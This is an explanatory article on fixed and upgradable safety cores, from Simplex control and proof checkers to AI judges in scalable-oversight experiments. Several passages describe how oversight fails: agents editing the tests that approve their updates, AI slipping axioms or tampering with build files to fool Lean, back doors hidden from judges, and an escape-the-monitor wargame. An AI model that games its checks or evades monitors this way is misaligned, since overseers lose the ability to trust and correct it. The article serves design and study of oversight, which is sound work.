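# Fixed and upgradable safety cores for systems that keep improving

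## What a safety core is and why changing it is hard

A safety core is a small, trusted part of a larger system that checks, limits or overrides the rest. Engineers build one when the rest is too complex to verify and too useful to leave out. Aircraft, medical pumps and industrial plants use safety cores, and researchers now apply the idea to AI agents that rewrite parts of their own software. The rest of the system is called the untrusted component, which means only that nobody has shown it to be safe. It usually performs better than anything in the core.

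Developers also tend to replace untrusted components with better ones, and a core that suited the old version may not suit the new one. Designers can keep a fixed core, which nobody changes once it is trusted, or an upgradable core, which they may replace or extend after an approval step. Both have drawbacks, which are easiest to see in the best-known design for a safety core.

### The Simplex architecture

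*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes the current form of the design. The untrusted component runs the system in ordinary conditions. A baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it keeps the system safe when it starts in certain states, which make up the recoverable region. Switching logic monitors the system and hands control to the baseline controller whenever the system is about to leave that region.

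One example is a car driving toward a wall. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA's Langley Research Center proved a version of this example safe in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*. The untrusted component is the driver, which can be a person or a neural network as long as its acceleration stays under a known limit. The baseline controller is the brake.

Suppose the wall is 110 metres away, the car must stop at least 10 metres short of it, and the car can accelerate or brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At full throttle from a standstill, the car passes the 50-metre mark at about 22 metres per second and needs the remaining 50 metres to stop, so that mark is the last safe point to switch to braking. But the switching logic reads position and speed only at intervals. If it reads them once a second, the car could pass the mark just after one reading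 and keep accelerating for most of a second before the next. The switching point therefore has to move back to about 30 metres. Slagel and colleagues discovered that their own system needed a limit on the sampling interval while they were trying to prove the system safe.

The core does not have to judge how well the driver drives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as a separation of capability from authority, where the learned controller proposes actions but its power to carry them out depends on the core. The baseline controller does not have to be as capable as the learned one, because its only job is to keep the system safe. The proof for the car therefore covers every driver that respects the acceleration limit, including drivers nobody has built yet. This makes Simplex attractive for a system that keeps improving.

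The guarantee has conditions, though. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex simply assume a verified baseline controller and correct switching logic, and without that verification the guarantee is gone. There is a performance cost too. Proof methods overestimate where the system might drift, so the region that engineers can prove safe is smaller than the true one, and the core steps in more often than it needs to. (Engineers can extend the region later with further proofs.)

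The Boeing 777 is an in-service example of the same trade. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes its two flight controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated and specific to the 777. The secondary one is based on control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under its normal controller, the 777 is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can keep stable, so the mature design limits what the newer one may do.

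### A design made for upgrades

Simplex was originally meant to make upgrades safe, though people now usually present it as a way to contain an unreliable controller. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) opens with a factory whose research department had improved the yield and quality of a product on a pilot plant. The change to the control software was minor, but the line manager refused it because the technician who wrote the code had left and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the whole process. With a trusted fallback, a bad upgrade reduces performance somewhat, but the plant keeps running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors.

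The first basic requirement in the 1995 report is that an architecture for evolving systems "must itself be evolvable". Sha and colleagues argue that every design trades some qualities against others, such as flexibility against efficiency, and that a trade can be optimal only for one environment at one time. They therefore built everything from one kind of part, the replacement unit, which engineers can swap while the system runs. They describe the optional safety unit, which holds the baseline controller, as a "trusted and privileged" unit of the same family.

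The swap happens in stages:

1. The system creates the new unit alongside the old one.
2. The new unit receives live input, plus any stored state it needs, and starts computing. The system monitors its output but does not use it.
3. The upgrade manager waits until that output converges to a stable point.
4. The manager turns the old unit's output off and the new unit's output on. It can then delete the old unit.

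When several units have to change together, the manager waits for all of them to settle and then switches them at the same moment. If any switch fails, the system goes back to the old units. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to edit the control software, even by adding bugs. The edits could improve the control but not make it worse.

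This procedure suits the untrusted component, because the safety unit catches whatever the monitored run misses. It suits the safety unit less well, because nothing backs that unit up. Stage 3 establishes that the new unit has settled, but not that it is correct. The monitored run also covers only the situations that arise while it lasts, and a safety controller is needed most in rare emergencies. A week of agreement between the old and new units, with no emergency, is little evidence that the new one would handle an emergency correctly. The report explains how to swap a unit, but gives no procedure for deciding whether a new safety unit deserves the trust people placed in the old one.

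Running several copies of the core does not remove the difficulty. Standard practice in 1995 was to run identical software on several computers and act on the majority's output. Sha and colleagues identified an "upgrade paradox" in this arrangement. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it wherever their outputs differ, so even a good upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two buggy computers outvote the good one and the system fails.

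They solved this by having one computer, the leader, control the plant while the others check whether the plant's behaviour stays within a written set of constraints. The machines' outputs are no longer compared with each other. If a majority finds a violation, it removes the leader. According to the report, this takes at most two of the longest sampling periods once the violation is detectable, a bound that the same three researchers proved in a separate paper. An upgraded leader can therefore behave quite differently from the other computers, provided it meets the constraints. One improved machine can improve the whole system, and no fault confined to that machine can degrade it, but everything now depends on the constraints being right.

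### The regress of trusted updates

People trust a core because somebody examined it, whether by proof, by testing or through long use. When an engineer wants to replace the core, some procedure, called the gate, has to accept or reject the replacement. If the gate accepts an unsafe core, no other part of the system will catch the mistake, so the gate needs as much trust as the core. But its designers had a certain kind of core in mind, so sooner or later the gate will need to change too. Whatever approves that change also needs trust, and so on, which is a problem called the regress of trusted updates.

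Computer security has the same problem with firmware, the code that runs a device's hardware and starts a computer before its operating system loads. Many devices accept new firmware only if it carries a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. The program that checks the signature, and the stored key it uses, can change only through another signed update or through a person physically present at the machine. If a thief steals the manufacturer's private key, malicious firmware signed with it passes every check. The 2017 draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the element at the bottom of such a chain of trust a root of trust, which has to be trusted partly because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". According to the draft, vendors typically protect a root of trust by making it impossible to change or by verifying every change before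 it takes effect.

The regress also has a mathematical version. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers a tower of AI systems in which each system supervises the one below it, and every supervisor is fully general and modifies itself. He proves that no algorithm can decide in advance whether such a supervisor will still do its job after its next modification, so the top of a finite tower is always uncertified, however many levels are added.

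The proof rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every possible system, but a safety core does not need one. A gate can accept a change only when it finds a proof that the change is safe, though it will then reject some safe changes. Simplex needs even less at run time, because its switching logic checks the plant's current state and does not predict what the untrusted component will do. A core as general and changeable as the system it guards still has the same problem, which is a strong reason to keep cores small.

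In practice, designers stop the regress in one of two ways. They can refuse all changes to the core and trust only its original examination, or they can allow changes through a gate and trust the gate.

The main objection to a fixed core is that it may lose the ability to judge what it guards. A core like the car's brake is fairly safe from this, because stopping distance does not depend on how clever the driver is. The risk is greater for cores that have to recognise success or failure. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that improve their own learning, reports that a saved verifier in a system called SEAR was wrong on 91% of the later robot trials it passed. This shows that a saved check can keep approving results after its approvals have become unreliable, though we can't tell from one verifier in one system how often that happens.

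The main objection to a gate is that it makes mistakes, and it has to judge many changes when a system keeps improving. Changes that each look harmless can add up to a large loss of safety, called erosion. The system may also learn what the gate rewards. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents that modify themselves, warns that an agent optimising against a critic has an incentive to find shortcuts, and that an agent that both proposes and accepts its own updates ends up in a "self-confirming loop".

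### Code, standard and approval data

Arguments over whether to fix the core often run together three things that designers can fix or change separately. The core's code does the checking. The standard is the property the code checks for. The approval data are the tests, records and other evidence that the gate uses when someone proposes a change. For the braking car they look like this:

| Part | In the car | A possible change |
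| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | The program that reads position and speed and triggers the brake | Reading them ten times a second instead of once |
| Standard | Never come within 10 metres of the wall | Never come within 5 metres |
| Approval data | Proofs, test drives and logged emergencies | Adding test drives on a wet road |

Faster readings would let the car keep accelerating to about 48 metres instead of 30, giving the driver a good deal more freedom without changing the standard. An engineer can prove that this change is safe, but not that 5 metres is an acceptable margin. That is a decision about how much risk to take, and the people who bear the risk have a claim to making it.

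Much of the case for a fixed core is actually a case for a fixed standard. Gumbau Mezquita argues that if a safety criterion changed to match whatever the system did, every system would pass and the word "safe" would lose its meaning. But he argues that the evidence that a system meets the criterion has to be produced again each time the system changes.

Keeping the standard fixed can even require new code. Suppose the car's brakes wear until they can slow it at only 4 metres per second squared. A core that still assumes 5 could hand over at the 50-metre mark at 22 metres per second, as before. The car would now need more than 62 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall even though nobody had changed the core or the standard.

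Sha gives a software example of the opposite kind, in which new code brings only benefits. An unverified fast sorting program runs under a verified checker, and a slow verified sorter takes over if the fast one returns a wrong answer or runs late. Engineers can later replace the slow sorter with a faster verified one, which improves the worst-case speed without changing what "correctly sorted" means.

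Some recent designs keep more than the standard fixed. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an agent system whose core stays unchanged across six releases, and later gates check that the original safety properties still hold. A computer verified the core's key property on a model of the system, so the proof applies to the running software only to the extent that the model matches it.

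Approval data get the least attention of the three and are probably the easiest to corrupt unnoticed. If an agent can edit the tests that decide whether its updates pass, its score may rise because the tests got easier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes checking for this by running the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference on the same frozen set of candidate updates, then seeing which decisions changed and whether the changes agree with independent outcomes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends using a success measure that the candidate cannot rewrite and not letting any changeable part both propose and judge a change.

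*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* goes further and recommends allowing only additions to an agent's critic, such as new tests. This works if an update must pass every test, since an extra test can then only make acceptance harder. If acceptance depends on an average score, adding easy tests makes it easier. These are design recommendations, and none comes with a measurement of how much it improves safety.

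The code and the standard are easy to separate for brakes and sorting programs because their standards can be written in a line of mathematics. They are much harder to separate when the core is itself a trained model that decides, say, whether another system's work is honest. Nobody has written that standard down in full. It exists partly in the model's training data and partly in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so retraining the model to run better may also change what it counts as honest. A designer can still keep the approval data separate, as a set of human-judged cases that neither model can alter. But the code and the standard now change together, so the designer again has to choose between a fixed core and an upgradable one.

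## Which judgements survive a growing capability gap

Whether a core can stay unchanged while the untrusted component improves depends mostly on what it has to judge. Take an AI agent that writes software for a company. Its core might have to answer questions like these:

| Question for the core | Kind of judgement |
| --- | --- |
| Does this command write only to the project folder? | Limit |
| Has the agent spent more than its daily budget? | Limit |
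| Does the attached proof show that the new function never reads past the end of its memory? | Certificate |
| Does this update carry a valid signature? | Certificate |
| Does the new code hide a back door? | Open |
| Is the agent's report on its own work honest? | Open |

In a limit check, the core compares a state or an action with a stated boundary. In a certificate check, it verifies evidence that someone else supplied, such as a formal proof, even if it couldn't produce that evidence itself. In an open judgement, it decides whether something is harmful or dishonest when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

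Some of the core's judgements hold up better than others as the agent becomes more capable. If the core sees every write, an agent that codes ten times better still can't pass off a write outside its permitted folder as one inside it. But that agent is probably much better at hiding a back door, and experiments with AI judges have measured how their accuracy falls as the system they judge gets stronger. Limit checks and certificate checks can avoid that decline because their guarantees can cover every possible component, and because checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it.

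### A sorter that nobody has to trust

Sha's sorting example, in which a slow verified program backs up a fast unverified one, has both features. The slow program is bubble sort, and the arrangement works like this:

1. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, which keeps a fault in the fast one away from the slow one.
2. The fast program works on the list only through a small verified object named "permute". This object can move items around but cannot change, add or delete any.
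3. A timer starts, set according to the fast program's promised speed.
4. If the fast program finishes in time, the core reads through the result once and checks that every item is in order.
5. If the result passes, the core outputs it. If it fails, or the timer runs out, bubble sort does the job.

Step 2 matters as much as step 4. A program that returned "1, 2, 3" for every input would pass a check on order alone. Permute ensures that the output contains the same items as the input, so any output in the right order is correct.

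Checking that a million items are in order takes 999,999 comparisons, while a good fast sorter needs roughly 20 million and bubble sort can need about 500 billion. The core therefore does very little work unless the fast program fails. Sha points out that the arrangement is "provably correct for all possible new sorting components", including a person who sorts the list by hand. The proof doesn't depend on how the fast program works, so a new version needs no new proof. The guarantee on speed is weaker, because a program that always times out makes the whole system slower than bubble sort alone.

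Sorting is an unusually easy case because the core can check whether an answer is right. With a complex controller, often nobody can say whether a command is the correct one. In Sha's approach, the core only has to establish that the system will still be within its stability margin after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, even though some may not be correct.

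A hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine also depends on a component that nobody can verify, the patient. The pump can't measure how bad the pain is, but it can block a dangerous dose. A limit check doesn't judge the quality of a component's output, so it doesn't weaken when that quality goes beyond what the core could recognise.

### Checking an escape plan

In ordinary Simplex, engineers have to prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe, but there is no direct way to build a provably safe one when the system's dynamics are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Neither the backup controller nor the component it backs up is verified, and the backup can be a neural network.

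The core always holds one stored plan, which is a sequence of commands that keeps the system safe forever if the last command repeats indefinitely. At each step:

1. The untrusted component proposes the next command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with that command.
3. The core works out where the plan leads. It runs a simulation if the system is predictable, and otherwise computes every state that the system could reach.
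4. If all of those states are safe, the new plan replaces the stored one. If they are not, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The core carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

The car from the previous section, which has to stop within 100 metres of its starting point, shows how this works. Suppose the driver holds full throttle and the core checks once a second. At each check, the backup controller proposes one more second of throttle followed by braking to a stop. The first four plans would end 5, 20, 45 and 80 metres from the start, so the core accepts them. After four seconds, the car is at 40 metres and moving at 20 metres per second, and the new plan would end at 125 metres. The core rejects it and follows the stored plan, whose next command is to brake.

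Without further input, the car would now stop at 80 metres. But after one second of braking, the driver could ask to coast for a second. The car would then stop at 95 metres, so the core would accept the plan and give control back.

The proof of safety is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, the core only ever replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, and carrying out one step of a safe plan leaves a safe remainder. The system therefore stays safe whatever the two controllers output. The escape plan serves as a certificate that the core only has to check, so the core never has to find an escape plan itself.

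Better untrusted parts also make the core less intrusive. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the untrusted component keeps full control if it only proposes commands that leave some escape, the backup controller always finds an escape when there is one, and the core accepts every safe plan. An engineer can improve either controller without proving anything new about it. In one test, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle. Two of them collided without the core, but with it all 15 crossed in a pattern that resembled a roundabout, staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

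The method needs some state in which the system can safely remain. A car can stop at the roadside, a drone can land, and a group of planes can fly in circles that don't intersect. Other systems, such as a software agent that has moved half a company's database to a new server, may have no such state.

### Machine-checked mathematics

The best evidence that a simple checker can keep up with a much more capable component comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof but cannot itself find proofs of hard theorems.

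On 7 August 2026, a team at Anthropic set dozens of copies of its Claude model to work on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. The copies finished on 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

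The agents made mistakes. On the last day, an agent acting as a reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found the counterexample. Errors like this waste time, but a sound kernel keeps them out of the finished theorem because it accepts no proof of a false lemma.

On 26 October, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many small ones. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe an issue in one published argument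 that they had to work around. Checking the proofs in Lean, a program with no built-in knowledge of group theory, was a stricter test than the expert review that had accepted those papers.

The checker is tiny by comparison. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a complete second checker for Lean single-handedly, and the simplified version of Lean's language that he uses to reason about it has only six kinds of expression. (The kernel itself handles somewhat more, including extra features that make it faster.)

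Both theorems already had human proofs, and hardly anyone doubted them. The agents were trying to prove something true, so fooling the kernel would have gained them little. The two projects are strong evidence that a simple checker can verify work far beyond anything it could produce, but they are therefore weaker evidence that it can withstand a component trying to get a false statement accepted.

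### Slow checks

Checking work can take much less effort than doing it and still be slow. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to prove the same theorem in Lean by a more modern route, found that Anthropic's proof took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The delay hardly matters for a theorem, but a car's safety check must finish before the car has to act.

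Black-Box Simplex falls back on the stored plan when a check is late, so delay reduces performance but not safety. The loss could still grow as the component improves. If better plans are also more complicated, the core may run out of time to check them more often, and the system will spend more time on the backup.

The core should also control how long it spends on a check, as it does with the timer in the sorting example. In the Fermat project, about 11,700 of the proof files set their own limits on how much computation Lean could use. Some raised the default limit 2,000-fold, and some removed it. This was harmless because the project had no deadline, but in a core that has to answer in time, an untrusted component that set its own limits could stall the check.

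Certificates can also depend on the version of the software that reads them. When the Fermat project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 26% of its proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. Much of this work probably came from changes to the library and the tools around the kernel. Still, a designer who upgrades a certificate-checking core has to plan for redoing old certificates that were valid.

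On the other hand, certificates are getting much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a smaller experiment in which agents running on three personal subscriptions formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. A core that only accepts outputs with proofs rejects a lot of good work when proofs are hard to produce. As the untrusted component gets better at writing proofs, the core can approve more of that work without being changed.

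### Flaws in the checker

Everything so far assumes that the checker is correct, but the untrusted component gets better at finding the checker's mistakes as it improves. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug outside the kernel that let Lean approve a nonsensical proof. The firm's staff came across the bug while using an AI model to review code.

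Carneiro considers three defences: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing helps least, because serious flaws tend to be in cases the developer never thought of. With a second checker, a false proof has to get past two programs written by different people. This helps, but less than two unrelated safeguards would, because programmers make similar mistakes, and if the underlying theory is wrong, every faithful implementation will be wrong too.

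Lean4Lean is written in Lean, which makes it less independent than checkers in other languages but lets people prove theorems about it. Carneiro has done only part of that work. He found an error in one of his earlier proofs about Lean's theory, so some results he had called theorems are conjectures again, though his argument that the logic is sound didn't depend on them. Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's original checker, a modest slowdown for a second check.

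Anthropic ran the Fermat proof through a second checker, nanoda, written in Rust, which accepted everything. But Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, rates external checkers as only partial protection and warns that AI could bypass the kernel, tamper with stored build files or slip in new axioms. To look for this kind of cheating, Buzzard had an agent flag every line of the Fermat proof that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it found and judged them harmless.

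### What the core cannot see

A guarantee described as covering every possible component covers only those that act through the channels the core controls. The proof for the car assumes a maximum acceleration, so it no longer applies if the next version has a motor that can exceed that maximum. Similarly, suppose a core checks every file a software agent writes, and the developers then give the agent a web browser. The limit on files still holds, but the agent can now do harm without writing a file.

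More capable components may also find new uses for channels they already have. For example, a core can check that an agent emails only colleagues, but the addresses don't show whether an email persuades one of them to do something the agent isn't allowed to do.

Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because the proof contains everything the kernel needs. A core for a physical system depends on its sensors and on a model of how the system behaves. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model, and defend this by pointing out that traditional control theory does too. That defence is reasonable for a plane or a car, but much weaker for an agent that deals with people, since nobody has an accurate model of how people will respond.

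Sha's permute suggests a partial remedy. Sha took away the fast program's ability to change items, so the core did not need to compare the two lists afterwards to check for changes. Designers can also take away an agent's network access or its ability to spend money, though each removal makes the agent less useful.

### When the standard is not what people meant

In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the record of the Lean community's forum, a user posted a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that takes a few lines. The theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Just above the proof, the user had redefined powers so that every power equals 1. The statement still looks like Fermat's, but it now means only that 1 + 1 is not 1, which is true. The kernel checked the proof correctly, but the standard it applied no longer required what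 a reader would think it did.

For the real Fermat proof, Anthropic closed this gap with a tool named comparator. According to the package index Reservoir, the tool takes one file that states the theorem, another that supplies the proof, and a list of axioms the proof may use, then confirms that the proof establishes that exact statement. A reader who relies on Mathlib's definitions can trust the result after reading one line, without looking at the other 13 million. This matters because theorem names inside the proof can mislead. Some theorems are named after famous results by Wiles and others but prove only the special cases the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general versions.

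The approach gets harder as the standard gets longer. The statement about finite simple groups has to define sixteen infinite families of groups of one type and 26 exceptional groups. If one of those definitions were loose enough to let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove and the kernel would accept the proof, so somebody has to read the definitions. Testa observes that people tend to notice quickly when a definition drifts from its purpose, while AI agents are less aware of what it was for. That is a problem now that agents write most of the definitions.

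In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, argues that AI-written Lean code carries an important signal only after certain tests, and that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

Safety standards are usually harder to get right than mathematical statements. For example, "never come within 10 metres of the wall" leaves out pedestrians. A cautious driver might never expose the omission, but a driver that searches hard for the fastest route may well find one that runs through a crowd. The core would then protect people less than before, even though it enforced its standard perfectly. Adding pedestrians to the standard helps, but the core then has to recognise them in camera images, which is an open judgement.

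Designers can sometimes replace an open judgement with a limit. If new code runs without a network connection, for example, they don't need to judge whether it would leak customer data. This works as long as the code is useful offline. But no obvious limit could replace the judgement of whether an agent's report on its own work is honest. For questions like that, the core needs a judge, and how far the judge lags behind the agent in capability matters a great deal.

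## How far a weaker AI judge falls behind, and what a stronger one gains

One way to measure the lag is to have one AI model try to get something harmful past another, the judge, and count how often the judge wins. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 language models. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Designers can use the method to roughly predict how well a judge will cope with a much stronger agent.

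### Rating judges and attackers

The method uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the judge's rating is G and the attacker's is H, the judge's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A judge has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, about 24% when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Suppose the contest is to hide a back door in a program, and the judge has to find it. The researchers work in four steps:

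1. Every model plays both roles against the other models, and the researchers record how often each judge beats each attacker.
2. They find the ratings that best fit all these win rates. Each model gets one rating as a judge and another as an attacker, because a model can be good at finding back doors and bad at writing them.
3. They plot both ratings against the model's general ability. For this they use its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.
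4. They fit one line to the judges' ratings and another to the attackers'.

A designer can then use these lines to forecast how often the core will win. If the judges' line gives 1,000 for the model in the core and the attackers' line gives 1,200 for the agent it guards, the core should win about 24% of the time.

A model's skill at a game can stay flat as its general ability rises, because below a certain level it can't play at all and above another level extra ability doesn't help. Engels and colleagues checked this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player can force a win by leaving the opponent on 1, 6, 11 or 16, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then bring the total up by exactly five. The models' ratings were flat at first, then rose with general ability, then levelled off once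 the models had found this strategy. A judge that has reached this upper level at its task gains nothing from an upgrade.

### Four contests

The main experiments used four games:

- **Mafia.** One player secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates another player each night. Five villagers, who play the judge's role, discuss and vote each day on whom to remove.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the judge picks a winner.
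- **Backdoor Code.** The attacker alters a program so that it gives a wrong answer on one secret input but still passes its ordinary tests. The judge reads the code and decides whether it contains a back door.
- **Wargames.** One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. Another plays the monitor trying to stop it, and a third narrates and decides who won.

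The table shows how the ratings changed as models became more capable, and Engels and colleagues' estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the judge.

| Game | Attackers | Judges | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Improved | Improved faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Stayed level | Improved | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improved quickly | Improved slightly | 10.0% |
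| Wargames | Stayed roughly level | Improved | 9.4% |

A judge that picks a side at random in Debate is right half the time, so the Debate figure is barely better than guessing even though it looks the best. The Wargames figure is low even though the judges improved and the attackers didn't, so the weaker judges started a long way behind.

These estimates are all extrapolations, because the tested models span only 274 points and nobody observed a gap of 400. They also assume that the lines continue without levelling off and that the designer uses the best possible number of intermediate judges (explained below).

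The assumption about levelling off makes the Backdoor Code estimate doubtful. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their back doors worked. Among the back doors that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the judge. Once every back door works, this gain ends, so the attackers' line has to flatten unless stronger models also get better at hiding their back doors.

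They may well have done so by now. The strongest model in the experiment was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, far behind the models of late 2026. The back doors were also simple enough that people could often spot them, while a real attack can be spread over several files.

The games also differ from real oversight because the researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that plays an escaping AI in a story may not be able to carry out its plan. So the percentages are weak evidence about any particular core. Comparing the games is more useful, because it shows that a judge's chances of success depend heavily on the task. Engels and colleagues advise designers to look for tasks in which the judge starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the attacker does.

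*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes a different approach, which it describes as complementary. It combines methods for making agents act cautiously with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The resulting procedure supervises an agent while it works, so it doesn't help a designer predict how quickly a judge will fall behind.

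### A chain of judges

If a judge is too weak to oversee a much stronger agent, a designer can try to close the gap in stages. The trusted judge checks a slightly stronger model, which becomes the next judge if it passes. The process repeats until a judge is strong enough for the agent. This chain of judges amounts to an upgradable core.

The idea is older than language models. In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) proposed a chain of AI systems in which people need to understand and trust only the first. He said this would replace the hard problem of making AI friendly with the "somewhat easier problem of trust". When he announced the paper, he asked for help with a section listing the ways the proposal could be wrong.

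According to the Alignment Forum's summary, Armstrong accepted that the chain would be slow. Each system could improve only as far as its creator could understand it, and every level would add supervision.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. Suppose each link has a 95% chance of holding, meaning that a trustworthy judge passes on its role only to another trustworthy judge. The chance that ten links all hold is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, and after 14 links the chain is more likely to have failed than held. For a 95% chance that all ten links hold, each one would need about a 99.5% chance of holding.

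This calculation treats the links as independent, but judges that come from similar training may share blind spots. If each link has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the failures are related. Engels and colleagues also warn that real links may depend on each other, which could make errors larger or smaller.

More links mean more chances to fail, but they also make each step smaller, so each judge has an easier job. The table below applies Engels and colleagues' formula for this trade-off to an agent 800 points stronger than the first judge, assuming that each extra point of general ability raises a judge's or an attacker's rating by one point.

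| Judge's success against an attacker of equal ability | 1 link | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 91% | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 99% | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

In the first row, the judge has no advantage, and every extra link lowers the chance of success. In the last row, four links raise that chance from 50% to 88%, and eight links give slightly less than 88%. Engels and colleagues prove that when judges have a very large advantage, the best number of links is about one for every 174 points of the gap.

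A chain of judges helps only if each judge can usually catch an attacker as capable as itself. Adding more judges that can't do this doesn't solve the problem. Even when judges win 91% of the time against equally capable attackers, the chain succeeds only 33% of the time, which is far too low for a safety core.

The best number of links also depends on how much judges and attackers each gain from extra ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where judges gained more than attackers, the best number of links grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two links were best for a middle range of gaps, but beyond that range the attackers were so far ahead that a single link was best.

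The designer also has to know the ratings before choosing a chain. For code review, the designer can get them from a set of back doors that people have planted and labelled. For an open judgement, such as whether an agent's report is honest, there may be no cases with known answers, so the designer would have to guess how reliable each link is. The links are much more reliable when each judge can demand a certificate, because then it doesn't have to rely on its own judgement.

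### When a more capable judge is no better

The chain relies on stronger models being better judges. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* on one open-ended judgement, deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Scores from researchers outside that researcher's discussion agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time.

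The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model agreed about 41% of the time. Nearly all the models except Fable 5 did no better than chance could explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Upgrading a judge to a model that is better at coding might therefore not improve its judgement of research.

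Two weaknesses account for some of the errors. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

This second bias shows up mainly when both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

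A judge that performs this badly has a consistent preference for the wrong thing rather than just guessing, and an agent that discovered the preference could write proposals to suit it.

*TASTE* has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and the test can't reliably rank the models against each other. Its right answers are the researchers' preferences, and before discussion the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Commenters on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. One estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

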